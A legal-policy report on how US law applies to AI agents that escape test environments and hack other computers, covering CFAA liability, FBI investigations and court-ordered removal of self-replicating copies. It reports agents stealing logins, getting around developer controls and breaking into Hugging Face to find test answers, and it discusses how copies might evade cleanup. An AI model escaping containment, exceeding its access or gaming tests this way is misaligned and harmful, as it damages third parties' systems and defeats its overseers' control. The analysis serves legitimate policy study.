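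During a wave of attacks in fall 2026, CISA was still able to respond to "numerous" incidents involving AI attack tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organizations. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. Without that number, it's impossible to tell how close CISA is to its limit. At least five cabinet departments, the FBI and the CIA had disclosed breaches of some kind in the preceding weeks.

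If a self-replicating AI system reached several hundred companies over a weekend, CISA could warn all of them but could probably give hands-on help to only a few. Most of the others would turn to private incident-response firms. Those firms told Reuters in late November that they were seeing 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier, and some were turning victims away. Canadian officials have handled cases in which attackers using AI tools took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. At that speed, a victim's own staff would have to try to contain the intrusion first, perhaps before CISA had responded.

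## The FBI's role and whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies

While CISA helps victims repair their networks, the FBI tries to find out who or what attacked them. The FBI can start investigating before anyone knows whether a person is to blame. Prosecuting someone is much harder, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against computer intrusion, mostly punishes people and companies that break in intentionally. A user who sends an AI agent to break into other people's machines could face charges, but a developer whose agent escapes unexpectedly probably could not. Even repeated escapes would not by themselves prove intent.

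### Opening a case without a suspect

Most hacking investigations begin without a known culprit. Under the Attorney General's 2008 guidelines, FBI agents can open a preliminary investigation based on information or an allegation that a federal crime or a threat to national security may exist. A full investigation requires specific facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat. Neither type of investigation requires a suspect. Hugging Face's report in July 2026 would probably have met both standards, because stolen logins and unauthorized commands are typical of ordinary criminal break-ins. The possibility that a foreign spy service was responsible would have been another reason to investigate.

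Evidence can disappear quickly because many companies keep their logs for only a short time. *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the Justice Department's Justice Manual, therefore lets federal prosecutors take early steps to save evidence before they consult the department's specialists. The FBI can collect this evidence in several ways.

| Method | Does a judge have to approve it? | What it could provide after an attack by an AI agent |
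|---|---|---|
| Victim's consent | No | Logs, disk images and files the agent left behind |
| Preservation request | No | A provider must keep its existing records for 90 days, or longer if the FBI renews the request |
| Grand jury subpoena | No | A cloud customer's name, payment details and connection times, or a developer's own test logs |
| Search warrant | Yes | A customer's stored files, possibly including prompts and model weights |
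| Wiretap order | Yes | The agent's communications as it sends them |

These methods might have shortened the search for the source in July. The AI agents relayed their traffic through an application on Modal, so a subpoena to Modal might have produced the network address behind the traffic. A second subpoena, to whoever controlled that address, might have led to OpenAI. The public record doesn't show whether the FBI tried this.

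A search warrant or wiretap order generally requires probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime. A judge can easily infer this when the source of a break-in is unknown, but the inference weakens once investigators learn that an AI agent acted without instructions. The FBI could then find it harder to get new warrants. Investigators could still argue that a person might have released the agent deliberately, as long as they had not ruled that out.

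### Where the Secret Service shares jurisdiction

The CFAA also lets the Secret Service, part of the Department of Homeland Security, investigate hacking. The Secret Service has long investigated financial crime, so it might take part if an AI agent stole money from bank accounts to rent servers.

The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* gives the FBI primary authority over CFAA cases that involve espionage, foreign counterintelligence, or secret defense and nuclear information, except for offenses that affect the Secret Service's own duties. Under PPD-41, the FBI leads the investigation of a significant cyber incident, so the Secret Service would normally play a supporting role.

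### What counts as unauthorized access

The CFAA's most widely applicable offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The machine must be a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. It can be in another country if its use affects US commerce, so breaking into a server in Finland could count.

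The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. Under this ruling, a person exceeds authorized access only by entering a part of the computer that is off-limits to them. The Justice Department changed its manual the following year to match the decision more closely, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* (2022). Prosecutors won't bring a case just because someone broke a public website's terms of service.

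Under this test, the break-in at Hugging Face clearly involved unauthorized access. The agents used other people's logins and ran commands on machines that were closed to the public. Some of the logins had been sitting in a public dataset, but that didn't give the agents permission to use them. The agents' routine research on SEC and Census Bureau websites did not involve unauthorized access, because anyone may read public pages. The case of the German wiki is less clear. If the site let anyone post, agents that left messages there may have broken its rules without violating the CFAA.

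Intent is harder to prove. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, when entering the computer, why the entry wasn't allowed. Evidence could include a security barrier, a written warning or the defendant's own words. A website owner who discovers a company's agents on the site could therefore send the company a clear notice to stay out. If the company kept sending agents, it would be hard for it to claim ignorance. This wouldn't help an owner who doesn't know whose agents they are.

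### Damage and loss

Under the CFAA, damage means that data, software or a computer system has become less intact or less available. Deleting a file would qualify, and secretly changing a server's software probably would too, but copying a file might not. Section 1030(a)(5) contains three damage offenses that require different mental states.

| Offense | What the defendant must do | Mental state for the damage | Maximum prison term for a first offense |
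|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intentional | 10 years, or up to life if someone dies |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Reckless | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | None stated, but there must be damage and loss | 1 year |

The word "recklessly" in (B) applies only to the damage. The defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally, so a developer that was careless about its test environment has not committed the offense in (B) or the one in (C), which also requires intentional access.

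The 5-year and 10-year maximums apply only if the offense caused, or could have caused, one of six listed harms. Otherwise the maximum is usually one year. The easiest harm to prove is often a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, and prosecutors can add together the losses from related intrusions. Hugging Face's cleanup almost certainly cost more than $5,000.

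Another listed harm is damage to 10 or more protected computers within a year. A self-replicating AI system could pass that number quickly even if each owner lost very little. The experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues passed it in a typical run.

### The AI system as defendant

The CFAA applies to "whoever" commits one of its offenses. It defines a person as an individual, a company, a government body or another "legal or other entity". An argument that this last phrase covers an AI agent is unlikely to succeed after a recent appeals court decision.

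On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a browser with an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for its user, and Amazon had told the company to keep the agent off its site. The court held that the agent "is a tool, not a person", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so it lifted a preliminary order against the company.

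Prosecutors would have to find a person or company behind the tool. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes identifying the person as the challenging part. A runaway system may gain access that nobody intended.

The decision relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), so it doesn't protect developers in general. OpenAI, by contrast, ran the July agents itself, with no outside user giving them instructions. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes a greater risk of liability for companies whose own systems connect to someone else's. A court might well find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, but prosecutors would still have to prove that it did so intentionally.

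### A developer surprised by a first escape

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, doubts that the CFAA covers the 2026 break-ins. "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today," he told CyberScoop in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

The law's text supports Bailey, at least for a first escape. No one at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and its staff didn't connect the agents to the attack until July 20. Building a test environment that agents can escape from is careless at worst. The law's history supports Bailey too. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state required for the basic access offense from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and the Senate committee responsible explained that it wanted to punish intentional intrusions, not mistaken,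 inadvertent or careless ones.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the same events very differently at a Senate hearing on September 30. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on OpenAI's agents. He said the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

That substitution makes a large legal difference. A company can be guilty of a crime that its employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, because the law treats the employee's intent as the company's. If OpenAI's staff had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score, the company could have been criminally liable. But an AI agent isn't an employee, and if it is only a tool, it has no legally recognized intent to attribute to the company.

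Ohm's comparison is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for bringing charges under it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) also reports that Ohm considers it hard to hold anyone responsible under current law for what AI agents do, especially when no human intended a cybercrime.

Prosecutors could look for intent among the company's employees. Some courts have combined what different employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge. At OpenAI, different people knew about the message board, the forbidden internet access and the unauthorized administrator account. Together, those facts suggest the company knew its agents were getting around its controls. They don't show that it knew the agents would enter Hugging Face, and combining employees' knowledge is a weak way to prove an intention that no single employee had.

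Prosecutors might also try to prove intentional access through wilful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. If managers strongly suspected that their agents were breaking into other companies and switched off the network logs so that nobody would find out, prosecutors could argue that the managers effectively knew. OpenAI's responders, by contrast, investigated the alert on June 27 and let the test continue. Letting it continue may have been reckless, but they had looked at the evidence. Wilful blindness also normally substitutes for knowledge, so a court would have to accept it as proof of intent.

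It is illegal for a company to lie to FBI agents or destroy logs to obstruct their investigation, even if the AI system's escape and break-in were accidental.

### A developer after repeated escapes

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it hadn't known they might do so. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju thinks, another hack would be "at a minimum knowing".

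By the time Kajunju spoke, the known incidents went beyond the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's disclosures. Google had confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies, and researchers had found that OpenAI's agents took over the coding platform RubyGems in May, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). Large AI developers can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem.

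But Kajunju's argument proves only knowledge of a risk, and the main access offenses require intent. Some CFAA offenses use the word "knowingly", but each also requires something more. For example, the fraud offense requires an intent to defraud, and (a)(5)(A) requires an intent to cause damage. A developer that knows one test in a thousand might lead to a break-in is taking a risk with other people's computers, but it doesn't necessarily intend to access them.

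The incidents also had different causes. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warned against treating three of the early disclosures as one problem, because each seems to have involved different circumstances and control failures. In one of the Anthropic cases, the model's instructions described its whole environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. Knowing about that error would not have alerted OpenAI to the flaw in its Artifactory server.

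Kajunju's argument would be stronger if one company repeated the same mistake. For example, a developer's agents might escape a test through the same flaw three times and break into the same hospital each time. If the developer understood what happened each time but left the flaw open and restarted the test, a jury might infer that it had accepted the next break-in as practically certain. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, describes a similar standard in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). He thinks a company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would occur and build or prompt the system anyway.

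OpenAI's conduct in July fell short of this. It rebuilt the Artifactory server before restarting its tests, and the agents then got out through a different flaw. Prosecutors could call the restart reckless, but OpenAI could cite the rebuilt server as evidence that it was trying to keep the agents in.

Repeated incidents matter more in a negligence lawsuit than under the CFAA, because the victim has to show that the developer failed to guard against a foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that more frequent incidents would make the next one easier to foresee. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that a developer is like a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Nelson said the owner is responsible even without wanting the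 tiger to hurt anyone. The comparison fits civil liability, but the CFAA requires something closer to intent.

### A user who releases an agent recklessly

The best precedent is the first famous computer worm, which a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. It spread across the early internet and disabled many of its computers, though he hadn't meant it to do so much harm. An appeals court upheld his CFAA conviction in 1991 because he had intended the worm to enter computers without permission, and the law at the time did not require prosecutors to prove that he intended the damage.

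Someone who tells an AI agent to copy itself onto any machine it can break into would be in much the same position as Morris, even if they couldn't name the machines in advance. If the copies then disabled a hospital's computers, prosecutors could use (a)(5)(B) if the user had recklessly ignored the danger, or (a)(5)(A) if the user wanted the damage.

A careless instruction is harder to prosecute than a deliberate one. If a user asks an agent to find a dataset "by any means" and the agent steals a login to get it, prosecutors would have to prove that the user meant the instruction to include breaking in. Chat records could be the deciding evidence. A user who saw the agent say it was about to use a stolen password, and told it to continue, would have little defense.

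The *Perplexity* decision may make users easier to charge than developers, because it treats the user as the one accessing the other computer. But as McCarthy explains, the judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using agents. They applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. A user who gave a harmless instruction and got a surprising result could rely on the same rule.

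### Charges, lawsuits and proposed changes

The Trump administration had made prosecuting AI-assisted hacking a priority before the July break-in. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and the identity fraud and wire fraud laws against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

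The order's instruction makes cases against human hackers who use AI more likely, but it doesn't change what prosecutors must prove. It appears under the heading "Protection Against Criminal Actors", and a company whose AI agents act against its wishes fits that description poorly. The order also doesn't give victims any right to demand a prosecution.

According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), no prosecutor had filed criminal charges over the rogue-agent incidents by October 13, although California's attorney general had begun an inquiry. Prosecutors still appear to have filed no charges by early December. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so they could still act if new evidence showed that someone at a developer knew more than the company has admitted.

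Prosecutors also have discretion over whether to bring charges. The Justice Department asks them to consider how sensitive the computers were, whether critical infrastructure was at risk, and whether a new kind of crime needs deterring. It also tells them not to prosecute good-faith security research. OpenAI could describe its tests as research, but its agents entered Hugging Face to find answers and took no care to avoid harm, so the exception doesn't fit the break-in well. TechCrunch, quoted by Techdirt, suggested that prosecutors might be more willing to bring charges if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

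Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI. The CFAA lets victims sue, normally within two years, but they must show a violation, which again raises the question of intent. The law also bars CFAA suits over negligent software design, so a victim whose complaint is that a developer built a poor test environment would have to sue under other laws.

On September 29, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group claims that OpenAI violated California's computer-access law. It isn't asking for damages, but wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The law covers those who cause access to a computer as well as those who access it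 themselves, which could help the group. But it gives the right to sue to the owners and lessees of affected computers or data, so the group may have to show that it qualifies.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to fill the gap in the CFAA itself. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to 葉, the AI Agent Accountability Act would cover operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

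The developer rule would make a case like July's much easier to bring. OpenAI knew its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable, and the June 27 alert would be strong evidence against the company. However, Congress couldn't apply new criminal penalties to the July break-in, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

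Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could address that objection by punishing anyone who recklessly lets software under their control break into a computer, whether or not the software uses AI. But such a law might also threaten a student or security researcher whose experiment got out of control. Hawley's position also conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

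Another proposal, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers but would not change criminal law (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither bill appears to have become law.

### Why victims can't chase an intruder

A company that finds a runaway AI system on its network can delete it, block its traffic and cancel any stolen logins. It generally can't follow the system onto someone else's computer without the owner's permission, because that would be intentional unauthorized access, and the CFAA has no exception for self-defense. After *Van Buren*, a good motive doesn't make the access authorized either. The law therefore applies more clearly to an engineer who breaks into a server to stop a runaway agent than to the developer that lost control of it.

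The ban makes sense because intruders often work through other victims' computers, as the July agents did when they took over the application on Modal. If Hugging Face had traced the attack there and taken over the application itself, it would have been intruding on another victim and might have destroyed evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Without the ban, dozens of victims of a self-replicating system might try to clean the same machines at once.

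The disadvantage is delay, because a victim might see exactly where the next copy was running but have to wait for that machine's owner to respond. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each new copy took an hour or less. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims act outside their own networks in some circumstances, but neither passed. The 2015 information-sharing law protects some defensive measures, but not those that break into or substantially harm another party's system.

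AI tools for defenders may make accidental violations more likely. An article in Lawfare describes security agents that could respond far faster than any person. If a company tells such an agent to stop an attack by any means, the agent might follow the intruder into another company's servers. The safest approach is to give the agent no access beyond the company's own network.

The developer faces the same restriction. If its agents have left remote-control programs on a victim's machines, the developer may know the command that would shut those programs down, but sending it also means accessing the machines. The developer should get the victim's permission first, which may take only a phone call if it knows whom to call.

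The CFAA exempts the "lawfully authorized" work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. When a machine's owner can't be found or won't cooperate, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to search the machine remotely.

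## Removing copies from other people's computers by court order

With a judge's approval, the FBI can delete malicious software from thousands of private computers without asking their owners first. The bureau has done this several times against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that hackers control remotely. Prosecutors could probably get a similar warrant to remove copies of an AI system that someone had released on purpose. They would have a weaker case if the system had escaped by accident, because a warrant has to be connected to a crime. Past operations also took weeks or months to prepare, which is far too long to contain an AI system that can copy itself in an hour.

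The CFAA's exception for lawfully authorized investigative work protects FBI agents who delete a program from someone else's computer, but it doesn't authorize the search. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for that, as the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains. The exception doesn't mention private companies, so a security firm helping the FBI would want the court order to cover its work.

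### The legal tools

| Tool | Who applies | What they must show | Reach | Notice to owners of infected computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote warrant for damaged computers | FBI agent or federal prosecutor | Probable cause, in an investigation of a CFAA damage offense, with damaged computers in at least five court districts | One judge can cover the whole country | Reasonable efforts, which a judge can let the FBI delay |
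| Remote warrant for a hidden computer | FBI agent or federal prosecutor | Probable cause, and technology that conceals the computer's location | Any district, even if the FBI doesn't know which | Same |
| Seizure of a server or domain name | Federal prosecutor, usually with the FBI | Probable cause that the property is connected to a crime | Servers and domain companies that US courts can reach | Goes to whoever held the server or domain |
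| Civil injunction | Attorney General | A person is committing, or about to commit, fraud or another listed offense | Any federal court can issue one against the defendants | No specific rule |

Until December 2016, a federal judge could usually approve a search only within their own district. The country has 94 districts, and the Justice Department argued that getting warrants in all of them at once would be "impossible as a practical matter". The courts responded by adding Rule 41(b)(6) to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which created the two kinds of remote warrant in the table.

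The FBI must carry out a remote warrant within 14 days, and in the daytime unless the judge finds good cause for another hour, according to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*. It must then make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt, and can send both electronically. A separate law lets a judge delay this notice, generally for up to 30 days, if telling owners immediately might lead suspects to destroy evidence.

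Seizing a server can be simpler than cleaning every infected machine, because many botnets receive commands from a few control computers. The FBI disabled the control devices of Cyclops Blink, a botnet of thousands of devices that Russian military intelligence allegedly ran, without accessing the other infected devices. Prosecutors can also seize a botnet's domain name, the web address that infected machines contact for commands. They did this in 2018 under forfeiture law, which lets the government take property connected with certain crimes.

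Injunctions were the main alternative before the 2016 rule. In April 2011, the government sued the unknown operators of Coreflood, malware that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers to steal passwords and financial information. The complaint named 13 "John Does", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department moves to disable malicious software* (2011). A court issued a temporary restraining order on April 12 and later a longer-lasting injunction, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*. Owners of infected computers could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. In 2014, another court ordered domain registries to block the addresses behind the Gameover Zeus botnet and redirect its traffic to a substitute server.

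Both cases involved fraud and illegal interception of communications. The main injunction law, 18 U.S.C. 1345 (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), covers fraud and a few other offenses but not damage to computers. The Justice Department has warned that courts may therefore be unable to issue an injunction against a botnet that hackers use for other crimes, such as breaking into more computers. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Recommendation 4.5.3* (2022) proposed extending the law to hacking that damages at least 100 computers. But the law would still apply only "if a person is" committing the offense, so the government couldn't use it if nobody was behind the attack, although it can sue people it can't name.

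### Four operations

| Operation | What the FBI removed | US machines | Time from discovery to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange, April 2021 | Backdoors on email servers | Hundreds | 38 days from Microsoft's public report to the start of the warrant |
| Volt Typhoon, December 2023 | Malware on home and small-office routers | Hundreds | About six and a half months from a public warning about the hackers to the warrant |
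| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | Malware on Windows computers | About 4,258 computers and networks | About 11 months from discovery of the control server to the first warrant |
| Masquerade, announced April 2026 | Settings that sent internet traffic through Russian-controlled servers | Not announced, but in more than 23 states | Not public; the hackers had been active since at least 2024 |

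The Exchange operation removed web shells, small programs that let hackers control a server through the web. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft reported the attacks, and many owners cleaned their own servers, but a scan on March 31 still found hundreds of web shells. The FBI asked for a 14-day warrant starting on April 9. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) describes the FBI's plan to enter each web shell's password, save a copy as evidence, and send a command deleting the file at that exact location. FBI staff had tried the command on their own server and briefed an outside expert. The operation didn't fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware, so the Justice Department urged owners to do both.

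In the Volt Typhoon case, Chinese state hackers used old American routers to hide the source of their attacks. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* describes how investigators sent one of the botnet's own commands, which only infected routers would answer. They then instructed those routers to delete the malware and changed some settings to make reinfection harder. Owners could reverse the changes. The FBI had tested the deletion on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* puts the number of routers in the hundreds.

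PlugX is the closest of the four to a self-replicating system, because this version could spread between computers on USB drives. The French security company Sekoia found the malware's control server in September 2023, and French police had taken control of the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. Each time an infected American computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police could send PlugX's built-in self-delete command, which made the malware erase its files, remove the settings that restarted it, and stop running.

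The cleanup took a little over four months and required nine warrants. In December 2024, the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* still described numerous US computers as infected. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use several addresses over time, so the FBI did not necessarily miss 40,000 machines. However, a computer that stayed offline could not receive the command. Authorities used the same technique in ten other countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

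The FBI can also repair settings, as it did in Operation Masquerade. Russian military intelligence had reconfigured TP-Link routers to send some users of services such as Outlook to a server that stole their passwords. According to the Justice Department, the FBI's commands collected evidence, restored normal settings and blocked the hackers' original way in. Owners could undo the FBI's changes by resetting their routers.

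### Whether a warrant needs a human culprit

A self-replicating AI system that breaks into computers would probably meet the rule's requirement of damage. In the Volt Typhoon case, the FBI argued that installing unauthorized malware had damaged the routers by impairing their integrity, even though they still worked. A hidden copy of an AI model would damage a computer in the same way. A copy running on a server that the system had rented and paid for probably wouldn't meet the requirement.

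The copies must also be in at least five districts. If they were all in data centers in northern Virginia, the FBI could use an ordinary warrant from the local federal court. If they were in three districts, it might need three warrants, unless the system was concealing their locations.

The requirement of a crime is harder to meet. The rule covers only investigations of the CFAA's damage offenses, all of which require that a person or company acted intentionally. As with other search warrants, the FBI's chances of getting a warrant would depend on what investigators had learned so far.

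| What investigators know | Chance of a remote warrant |
|---|---|
| AI copies are breaking into computers, source unknown | Good, because this looks like ordinary hacking |
| Someone told the system to break into computers | Very good |
| A developer lost control of the system by accident | Doubtful |
| The system escaped by accident, but someone is now using the copies to attack | Good for those copies, less certain for the others |

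If the developer explained that the escape was an accident, an FBI agent applying for another warrant couldn't properly omit this from the application, even though the copies would still be just as dangerous.

The owners' innocence wouldn't prevent a search. In the Volt Typhoon affidavit, the FBI cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, that allows searches of property belonging to people the police don't suspect. But that decision also assumes that somebody has committed a crime.

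Without a warrant, the FBI could ask each owner for permission, which would be slow if there were thousands. It could also claim an emergency, since courts allow some urgent searches without a warrant. But deleting software from thousands of computers would stretch that exception far, and an owner could challenge it afterward. Congress could solve the problem more directly by letting judges approve the removal of software that is spreading without permission, even if no one committed a crime.

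### Finding and deleting the copies

The earlier operations worked because the FBI could reliably recognize the malware and send it commands. The FBI knew the web shells' locations and passwords, and it knew which commands would work on the router malware and PlugX. With an AI system, it might not be able to do either. The system's copies can also differ from each other, so a command that deleted one might not delete another.

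The weights are easier to recognize. If the system hasn't altered them, every copy has an identical file, often a very large one. But a business might have downloaded the same open-weight model for its own use. Deleting every copy of a popular Qwen model, for example, would break legitimate software. Investigators would need to look for the weights along with something else, such as the prompt that tells the agent to spread or a script that restarts it.

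Deletion could also harm the computer. The FBI was able to test its command on each type of router because there were only a few types. A self-replicating AI system could be running on company servers, home computers and hospital equipment, each with a different setup. If a copy had changed the machine's login system or replaced other software, removing it might lock out the owner. It would be safer for a hospital's own technicians to remove the copy with CISA's help.

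The FBI might also have no existing way into the machine. With a botnet, the FBI can often use the hackers' own connection to the infected computers. If the AI system had no such connection, investigators might have to use the same security flaw the system had used, or install their own program. The judges who drafted the 2016 rule expected the FBI to install software remotely in some cases. In the Volt Typhoon case, the FBI told the court that it was choosing a less invasive method.

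Some designs would make copies easier to remove. If investigators had controlled the server that sent commands to the scripts OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's machines, they might have been able to order the scripts to delete themselves, much as they did with PlugX. With a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, the FBI could start with the few machines that run the model, similar to how it disabled the control devices in Cyclops Blink.

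An AI system with no central point of control would be more like Kelihos, a botnet of tens of thousands of computers that passed instructions among themselves. The FBI got warrants to send those computers false routing information so they would communicate only with a server the FBI controlled. This worked because the computers accepted the information automatically, but an AI agent might check whether the new server was behaving like the other copies.

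An AI system might also react to the cleanup. The hackers behind a botnet of more than 200,000 devices tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting it, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. An AI copy that detected others disappearing could change its files or move to another machine without waiting for a human operator. No model is known to have done this against a police operation, but the FBI would be safer testing its method on an isolated copy first.

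### Whether the copies would come back

Deleting malware doesn't necessarily fix the vulnerability that let it in. The Exchange servers still needed Microsoft's updates after the FBI had deleted the malware, and the routers in the Volt Typhoon case were so old that their makers no longer fixed security flaws. A warrant can include some protection against reinfection, as the Volt Typhoon and Masquerade warrants did. But those measures blocked known routes, and an AI system could look for another.

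A partial cleanup might gain very little time. Suppose the FBI deleted 900 of 1,000 copies at once. If each of the remaining 100 made a new copy every hour, roughly the speed in the tests by Air and colleagues, there would be 1,000 again in less than four hours. If the number doubled only every three days, closer to what Zhou and Freeman expect from small models, getting back to 1,000 would take about ten days. Real growth would probably be slower than in the first case, because the copies would run out of easy targets. Still, the FBI would need to remove nearly all of them at about the same time, or first stop them from spreading.

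The FBI would also be unable to reach some copies. In all four operations it acted only on machines in the United States, and copies on foreign machines could reinfect the ones it had cleaned.

### Whether warrants can keep pace

Getting a judge's signature can be quick. Federal rules let an FBI agent apply for a warrant by phone or electronically, and agents swore to both the Volt Typhoon and PlugX affidavits by phone. Most of the delay in past cases came earlier, while investigators worked out how the malware behaved and found and tested a way to remove it.

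A warrant can also cover machines that the system hasn't reached yet. The Exchange warrant listed the web shells one by one, so it would not have covered a new one. The PlugX warrant covered any US computer that contacted the control server and answered its request for information, so the FBI could also clean computers that were infected later. Prosecutors could write a warrant for AI copies in the same way, describing the signs that identify a copy instead of listing machines.

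The warrant would have to describe the copies specifically, because the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to identify what the police may search and seize. If the copies changed so much that they no longer fit the description, the FBI would need a new warrant. It would also need a new warrant every 14 days, though the PlugX case shows that a court may keep granting renewals.

To save time in an emergency, investigators could test ways of removing common open-weight models from the usual kinds of server beforehand. They could also draft an application for a court order, with only the facts of the case left to add, which might cut the legal work to hours. This preparation would help less with an unfamiliar system, because the FBI would still have to study it before safely deleting anything.

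Saving evidence could also slow the cleanup. The FBI copied each web shell before deleting it, but web shells are tiny, while the larger model that Air and colleagues copied takes up about 119 gigabytes. Copying the model from 1,000 computers would mean moving 119,000 gigabytes. It would make more sense to save a few complete copies and take only the prompts and logs from the other computers.

### The privacy objection

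The 2016 rule was controversial because it lets one judge approve searches of thousands of computers whose owners have done nothing wrong. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules* (Raggi, 2015) says the committee that drafted the rule received 44 written comments, most of them opposed. The American Civil Liberties Union and other critics argued that mass remote searches could not be specific enough to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. They also objected that the FBI only had to make "reasonable efforts" to notify people, so some might never learn of the search. Others worried about searches of computers abroad, or thought Congress should decide.

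The committee replied that the rule only settles which judge can hear an application. The government must still show probable cause, and courts can still reject a warrant that is too broad. The committee also thought that a warrant gave people more protection than an emergency search without a judge. Caldwell, who headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, made the government's case for the change in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants* and noted that the committee had rejected the criticisms as misinformed.

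The government's conduct since then partly supports its case. In the four operations, it told the courts or the public that it was not collecting the contents of owners' files, apart from the malware. But it could keep those searches narrow because it knew exactly what to look for. The FBI might have to search much more of a computer to find an AI copy that hides under different names. The AI's logs could also contain the owner's emails or medical records if the AI had read them.

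One member of the committee voted against the rule because defense lawyers could challenge a search only after it had happened. The others answered that the same is true when police search a home. That answer is weaker for a runaway AI system, because there may never be a defendant. The owner of a searched computer could still sue, but many owners would have little reason to do so over the removal of a program they hadn't known was there. Judges might then approve many searches without hearing from anyone who disagreed with the government's reading of the rule.

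## How providers and developers can cut off a model, and who can order it

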